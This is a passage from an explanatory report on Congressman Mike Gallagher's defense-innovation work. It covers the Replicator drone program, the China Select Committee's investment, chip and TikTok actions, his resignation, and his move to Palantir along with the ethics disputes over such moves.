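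Schimpf blamed budgets that commit money years in advance. The Navy had recently given Saildrone, a maker of sailing drones founded by Richard Jenkins, a contract in 29 days, and ten of the company's vessels were at work off Florida 45 days later. But the Navy could turn a success like that into a lasting program only through the normal budget process, which takes two to three years.

Jenkins also gave the best argument against hurrying. His vessels had covered a million miles, and the company was still learning something from them every day. If the government had ordered five new platforms from him five years earlier, he said, "we would have given you the wrong thing." His warning is more persuasive because Saildrone, like Anduril, stood to gain from larger orders.

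Gallagher was at least as interested in an old product, Lockheed's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. Lockheed's chief executive, Jim Taiclet, said production could grow if the government committed to buying for more than one year at a time. Many of his suppliers, he said, did about 80 percent of their business with commercial customers and would not expand for an order that might not last. LaPlante had told Gallagher much the same in March, adding that a multiyear contract would probably cut the price by 5 to 10 percent. The House Armed Services Committee's *Industry Perspectives on Defense Innovation and Deterrence* (2024) records Khanna asking Taiclet to limit profits on weapons to 20 percent. Taiclet promised only to follow existing purchasing rules.

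### Replicator

On 28 August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems would be "attritable," meaning cheap enough to lose in combat, and would offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. DIU would buy them and hand them to the armed services.

This was close to what Brose had recommended at Gallagher's first hearing, and Gallagher said repeatedly that he wanted it to work. He invited Hicks to testify, but the subcommittee heard from three outside experts instead when it met on 19 October. Gallagher complained that Congress, industry and the public still had no details, and he asked again for Hicks to come. Khanna and one of the witnesses both said that the hearing had already led the Pentagon to start briefing people about the program.

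Gallagher worried mainly about how the Pentagon would pay for Replicator. Hicks had said it needed no new funds, so the money would have to come from something else, and Gallagher feared the Pentagon would take it from missiles. If the Secretary of Defense could push only one crash program through the bureaucracy in 18 months, Gallagher would have chosen long-range missiles, which the military already knew it needed.

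The witnesses disagreed about Replicator's purpose and how to pay for it, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Can It Work?* (2024).

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute wanted commanders to combine drones in unexpected ways, so that Chinese planners could not be sure what they would face. He thought matching China's numbers was the wrong aim, because China would be fighting close to home and could put out targets more cheaply than the United States could hit them. In written answers, he said that an invading fleet can sweep underwater drones like mines and shoot surface drones with guns, while small aerial drones do little damage to a large troopship. Together, the three types could slow the fleet and make it switch on its defenses, which would help American missiles find it. Combining them would take software to connect drones from different makers, and Clark thought that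 was Replicator's biggest unsolved problem.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security saw more value in having large numbers of weapons. American weapons had been getting more expensive and fewer for decades. Ukraine was reportedly losing 10,000 drones a month and replacing them with cheap commercial ones, a way of fighting that American forces couldn't copy. He also thought the Pentagon would learn to buy quickly through Replicator. The Pentagon had quickly bought equipment such as armored vehicles for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but only when the Secretary of Defense intervened. Scharre told Moulton that even a fully successful Replicator would leave the United States years behind Ukraine.

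William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute supported Replicator but thought "the odds at the moment are pretty much stacked against success." A normal weapons program took about eight years to get approved and funded, then 11 more to produce something usable. Greenwalt said Replicator would fail unless the Pentagon kept it outside the rules for normal programs. He shared Gallagher's concern about munitions and praised his FIRES Act, a bill that would have spent expiring defense money on missile production but did not pass. By Greenwalt's count, the Pentagon had lost the use of $127 billion in a decade because it did not spend the money in time.

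Clark first agreed that money for drones should not come from the missile budget. When Khanna asked him to set priorities, he said it might be worth buying a few fewer missiles to get the drones started. Scharre would have cut ground forces and short-range aircraft instead. The choice was hard because, in Clark's account of the battle, the drones would slow down the ships but missiles would still have to sink them.

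### What Replicator delivered

The first deliveries came in May 2024. According to FLYING's *DOD Confirms First Batch of Replicator Drone Deliveries*, Hicks did not say what the military had received, how much, or which units had it. Secrecy about weapons meant for use against China is reasonable, but it left Congress and the public with the problem Gallagher had complained about.

By its August 2025 deadline, Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems rather than thousands, according to officials who spoke to DefenseScoop (2025). The exact number is classified. Maher reported in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (2025) that T.S. Allen, who had directed the project at DIU until a few months earlier, thought it had been on track. MeriTalk reported that thousands more systems were on contract. But Hicks had promised to field thousands,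 and drones still on order cannot yet deter anyone. Replicator's defenders told The Washington Times (2025) that it had mattered more for changing how the Pentagon buys.

The reasons for the shortfall resemble the witnesses' warnings. Responsible Statecraft, summarizing reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, described systems that were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to build in quantity. The Pentagon had chosen some that were unfinished or existed only as a concept, which supports Jenkins's caution about buying unproven hardware. It also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones, which was Clark's main concern.

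In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator out of DIU and into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command, the other organization that Gallagher had recommended as a model in 2022. The group started with $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54 billion for it for fiscal 2027, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). PureSource News reported that only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget and that the rest depended on a separate spending bill.

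DIU therefore lost its best-known project within two years of its big budget increase. Beck left in August 2025, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, ran the unit for a time as acting director. DIU had left the under secretary's office in 2023, and this put the under secretary in charge of it again. The law didn't prevent this because it controls whom the director reports to, not which other job the director may hold. In April 2026 the statute still had the director report directly to the Secretary, according to PolicyRisk's *§4127 Defense Innovation Unit*.

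## How did the China Select Committee overlap with this work, and why did Gallagher leave?

The House created the China Select Committee on 10 January 2023 by 365 votes to 65, and Speaker Kevin McCarthy made Gallagher its chairman. During the debate, Gallagher recalled that the diplomat George Kennan had called the Soviet threat the greatest task American diplomacy had ever faced. He thought the Chinese Communist Party was an even greater test, partly because the American economy was so entangled with China's (Gallagher, 2023, *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition*).

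### Two committees with different powers

The House's founding resolution, *H. Res. 11* (2023), allowed the select committee to investigate China's economic, technological and military progress, hold public hearings and recommend policy. It also gave the committee most of the other powers of a standing committee, including the power to issue subpoenas. But the select committee could not act on bills, so it had to send its recommendations to the committees that write laws and rely on them to act.

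The CITI Subcommittee had a much narrower subject than the select committee, but it drafted part of the defense authorization bill, which Congress passes every year. Gallagher could therefore use the select committee to draw attention to almost anything China did and the subcommittee to change how the Pentagon worked. Some members, including Khanna, Moulton and Kim, sat on both. Khanna became the select committee's senior Democrat in January 2026, according to *United States House Select Committee on Strategic Competition*.

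### American money in Chinese AI

The select committee's main work on AI under Gallagher was an inquiry into American venture capital. In July 2023 he and the ranking member, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, wrote to GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures and Walden International. They added Sequoia Capital to the inquiry in October and published their findings in February 2024 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024). The five firms had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese AI and chip companies.

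About $1.9 billion of this went to AI companies. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *The CCP's Investors* (2024) divides most of it as follows:

| Recipients | Investment |
|---|---|
| ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | over $1 billion |
| Companies on US blacklists for supporting China's military | over $190 million |
| Other companies supporting the military | over $140 million |
| Companies on US blacklists for human rights abuses | over $130 million |
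| Companies supporting surveillance or linked to forced labor | over $20 million |

More than half of the AI money went to ByteDance. At least $330 million, about a sixth of the AI money, went to companies that the committee tied to the military. The rest of the $3 billion went to more than 150 chip companies, and the committee linked only about $180 million of that to the military. It counted the remainder because it considered any strengthening of China's chip industry dangerous. The $3 billion total is therefore a poor measure of how much American money reached China's armed forces.

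On the other hand, the committee examined only five firms, and they gave it incomplete records. One of the smaller firms had invested over $700 million in Chinese chips and AI since 2010, but the totals include only a fraction of that. GSR would give only a combined figure for five companies, citing Chinese data rules. Another firm said its staff in China were "scared to death" of providing even basic information.

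The investors replied that they had entered China during about 15 years of optimism. Sequoia pointed out that American policy had encouraged businesses to invest there, and the committee said the same in its own history of the period. But the committee also found that some firms' internal memos had listed Chinese government support as a reason to invest, and that one chip company received more than $35 million after the US government had blacklisted it.

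Besides money, the investors gave Chinese companies help that is harder to measure and impossible to take back. Walden's founder, Lip-Bu Tan, sat on the board of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and GGV introduced Chinese internet companies to American contacts.

In September 2023, soon after the inquiry began, GGV announced that it would separate its Chinese business, though it said it had been changing its approach since 2018. Sequoia had announced its own split in June, before the inquiry. The committee welcomed both splits but warned that American pension funds and endowments could keep investing in the new Chinese firms.

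Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi wanted Congress to ban investment in companies on existing blacklists, and to restrict investment in whole sectors such as AI. President Biden had ordered some sectoral limits in August 2023. Congress enacted restrictions on outbound investment in December 2025, through the NDAA for fiscal 2026.

### Chips and TikTok

The committee thought American policy contradicted itself by stopping companies from selling sensitive technology to SMIC while letting Americans invest in Chinese companies that could become similar chipmakers. Gallagher wanted tighter limits on sales as well as investment. In September 2023, after Huawei released a phone containing an advanced chip made by SMIC, he called for an end to all American technology exports to both companies. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on AI chips in October, but it had been considering the change since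 at least June, so Gallagher's pressure was probably not the main reason.

On 5 March 2024 he and Krishnamoorthi introduced his best-known bill, which would make ByteDance sell TikTok or lose access to American app stores. Their own committee could not take up the bill, so it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which approved it 50–0 two days later. The House passed it on 13 March. A revised version that gave ByteDance more time to sell became law in April as part of a foreign aid package.

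Civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, objected that the law would silence millions of users. Its sponsors replied that it regulated who owned the app, not what people said on it. Gallagher had weakened that reply by accusing TikTok of brainwashing young Americans into supporting Hamas, which is a complaint about content. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025 because of the risk that China would collect Americans' data. It did not decide whether fear of propaganda would have justified the law alone. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. In January 2026 a joint venture took over the American business, and ByteDance kept just under 20 percent.

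### From one committee to the other

The two panels' work overlapped most clearly on Taiwan. On 19 April 2023 the select committee played a war game about a Chinese invasion in 2027, run by the Center for a New American Security, where Scharre worked. The American side ran out of critical munitions within a week. Montgomery, who had told the CITI Subcommittee in February about the missile shortage, spoke at the select committee's follow-up discussion.

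*Ten for Taiwan* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023) recommended measures including contracts of up to five years for long-range missiles and more money for autonomous underwater and aerial vehicles. Gallagher told members that the report focused on measures that could go into the National Defense Authorization Act (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023). He was writing recommendations for a bill he would soon help draft as chairman of the Armed Services cyber subcommittee.

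Gallagher and several senators had introduced a bill to expand military cyber cooperation with Taiwan, which he told The Record would "arm Taiwan to the teeth in the cyber domain." The select committee endorsed the bill in May as its seventh recommendation. In June Gallagher offered the idea as an amendment to the NDAA, and a list from the U.S. House of Representatives (2023) appears to label it a select committee recommendation. The final law directed the defense secretary to seek such cooperation, Taiwan News reported.

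Although the proposal concerned cyber operations, it did not go through the CITI Subcommittee. Gallagher's amendment was to the part of the bill that belonged to Rogers, the full committee's chairman. The first package of changes to CITI's part, published by the House Armed Services Committee, contains no amendments with the select committee's label. Gallagher's changes in that package included raising DIU's status and ordering a study of psychological strain on military cyber teams. When the House debated the final bill, he thanked Rogers for including many of the select committee's recommendations, according to Vote Smart's *Conference Report on H.R. National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024*. The cyber proposal also did not originate with the select committee, since Gallagher, its chairman, had already introduced it as a bill.

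Rep. Krishnamoorthi's office's *‘Ten for Taiwan’ Recommendations Implemented in FY 2024 NDAA/IAA* lists at least one provision of the law under each of the ten recommendations. The missile provisions were substantial and included authority for multiyear purchases of 3,300 Tomahawk cruise missiles. Others were much weaker than what the committee had asked for. It wanted to send Taiwan weapons urgently, but the results included a report on an existing plan and another plan for making Harpoon missiles available to allies.

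Gallagher's announcements make the two jobs look more closely connected than they were. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Gallagher* (2023), his June statement, listed the select committee's Taiwan proposals together with DIU's promotion and two frigates for a Wisconsin shipyard. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairman Gallagher on Passage of NDAA* (2023) did the same in December. But none of the committee's ten Taiwan recommendations concerned DIU or the Pentagon's rules for buying software.

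The goals could also conflict. The December law banned federal agencies from buying drones made by DJI, a Chinese company, and Gallagher counted the ban as a success. There are good security reasons for it, but DJI made many of Ukraine's commercial drones, and Replicator also needed affordable drones. Denying China a market meant American companies had to learn to make an affordable substitute.

### Objections to the select committee

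All 65 votes against creating the committee came from Democrats, many of whom feared it would encourage hostility toward Asian Americans. Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi responded that they opposed the Communist Party, not Chinese people. The committee also held hearings and published recommendations on the repression of the Uyghurs, which members adopted unanimously, according to the South China Morning Post's *US House panel on countering China urges actions on Xinjiang and Taiwan*.

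Other critics thought the committee made war more likely. Protesters interrupted its first hearing with a sign that read "China is not our enemy." The committee wrote in its Taiwan report that its goal was "peace, not provocation," and that a war would be a catastrophic failure of American policy. More missiles and closer training with Taiwan could deter Beijing or alarm it, depending on how China's leaders interpret them, and the war game could not show how they would.

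The disagreement sharpened in April 2024, when Gallagher and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should try to win the competition with China instead of managing it. They hoped the Chinese people would come to seek a less repressive form of government, but said they were not calling for forcible regime change or war. Rush Doshi, who had worked on China policy in Biden's White House, replied that seeking an end to Communist rule would risk a much more dangerous confrontation and reduce allies' support for the United States. Gallagher's disclaimer only partly answers this objection, because Chinese leaders could feel threatened by the goal even if the United States never used force to reach it.

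### The resignation

Gallagher announced on 10 February 2024 that he would not run for a fifth term. Four days earlier he had helped defeat the House's first attempt to impeach Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary, which infuriated many Republicans. He said politics was never supposed to be a career, and he played down the anger over his vote.

On 22 March, the day he questioned Martell for the last time, Gallagher announced that he would leave the House in April instead of finishing his term. He said he had decided after talking with his family and had worked out the timing with Republican leaders. He later described death threats and a "swatting" incident, a false emergency call meant to send armed police to someone's home. He said he had accepted such risks when he took the job, but his family had not.

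His departure would leave 217 Republicans and 213 Democrats, so two Republican defections could defeat a party-line vote. Because he left after 9 April, the seat also stayed empty for more than six months. Under Wisconsin law, a vacancy that occurs after the second Tuesday in April of an election year must be filled at the regular autumn elections. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wanted the Speaker to make Gallagher leave sooner so that the district could hold an earlier election. Tony Wied, a Republican, won the seat in November.

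Gallagher had planned to leave on 19 April, but he stayed to vote the next day for aid to Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. His service formally ended on 24 April, when Biden signed the aid package, which included the TikTok law. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican and retired Air Force general, took over the CITI Subcommittee. John Moolenaar of Michigan became chairman of the select committee.

### Palantir

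Gallagher started work in June 2024 at Palantir, which sells software for combining and analyzing data and is one of the Pentagon's main AI suppliers. The company confirmed the hire on 22 August, though word of it had circulated earlier in the year, according to Axios' *Palantir hires China hawk Mike Gallagher* (2024). He succeeded Doug Philippone as head of the defense business, where he was responsible for finding contract opportunities and guiding research. He told Bloomberg (2024) that he would work full-time, and he reported to the chief executive, Alex Karp.

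Gallagher presented the Palantir job as a continuation of his work in Congress, with the same mission of "preventing World War III," according to Breaking Defense's *Palantir taps former GOP Rep. Mike Gallagher as new defense business head* (2024). Nextgov's *Mike Gallagher talks priorities as Palantir’s new defense business chief* (2024) described him as drawing on a decade of national security work. He has continued to speak about AI and China, including at a Washington conference in June 2025. *Mike Gallagher*, an undated biography from EXIM, the government's export bank, lists him as Palantir's head of defense and a distinguished fellow at the Hudson Institute, where his witnesses Clark and Patt worked.

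Palantir had an interest in the CITI Subcommittee's work because it supplied the main software for Maven, the AI program whose expansion Gallagher had asked Martell about in 2023. In late May 2024, about a month after Gallagher left Congress, the Army awarded Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. Gallagher had asked about Maven more than a year before he joined Palantir, and no public evidence connects him to the award.

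Two sets of ethics rules applied to the move. House members who negotiate for a private job must notify the Ethics Committee within three business days and stay out of matters that create a conflict of interest. The House makes the notice public only if the member steps aside from a matter. After leaving, former members may not lobby anyone in Congress for a year, so the ban on Gallagher ended in April 2025. The ban does not cover lobbying the Pentagon, which is a Palantir customer, and it allows former members to advise colleagues who lobby Congress.

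### The dispute over such moves

*Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025), by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, named Gallagher in a long account of Palantir's recruitment from Congress, the White House, the Pentagon and the CIA. The group also found that people had moved both ways between Palantir and a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into military use. Many of the recruits were known for warning about China, and the group argued that such warnings help Palantir persuade the Pentagon to buy more AI. Palantir did not respond to the group's request for comment.

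Gallagher held these views long before he worked for Palantir, so the company did not have to change his mind. The more plausible concern is that a contractor gains influence by hiring officials who already agree with it, because they know the people who make decisions and can argue its case sincerely. Companies also have legitimate reasons to hire these officials, since few other people understand how the Pentagon buys software.

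People have continued to move between Palantir and the government. In November 2026, Garrett (2026) reported in *Palantir hires a former Democratic senator as it faces scrutiny* that the company had recruited Jon Tester of Montana, who had led the Senate's defense appropriators. The same week, DiMolfetta (2026) reported a nomination in the other direction, to the agency that protects civilian networks, in *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*. Common Dreams' *Trump Nominates Palantir Executive to Head Cybersecurity Agency* (2026) cited Palantir's role in deportations and sensitive government data projects as a reason for concern. By then, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), Palantir was emphasizing the protection of civilians in its case for military AI.

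The company has also benefited from the kind of rapid buying Gallagher wanted, though without the competition Schimpf recommended to him. *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) describes a memo that ordered defense agencies to find uses for Palantir's software. The memo did not give the justification the law requires for buying from a single company without competing bids.
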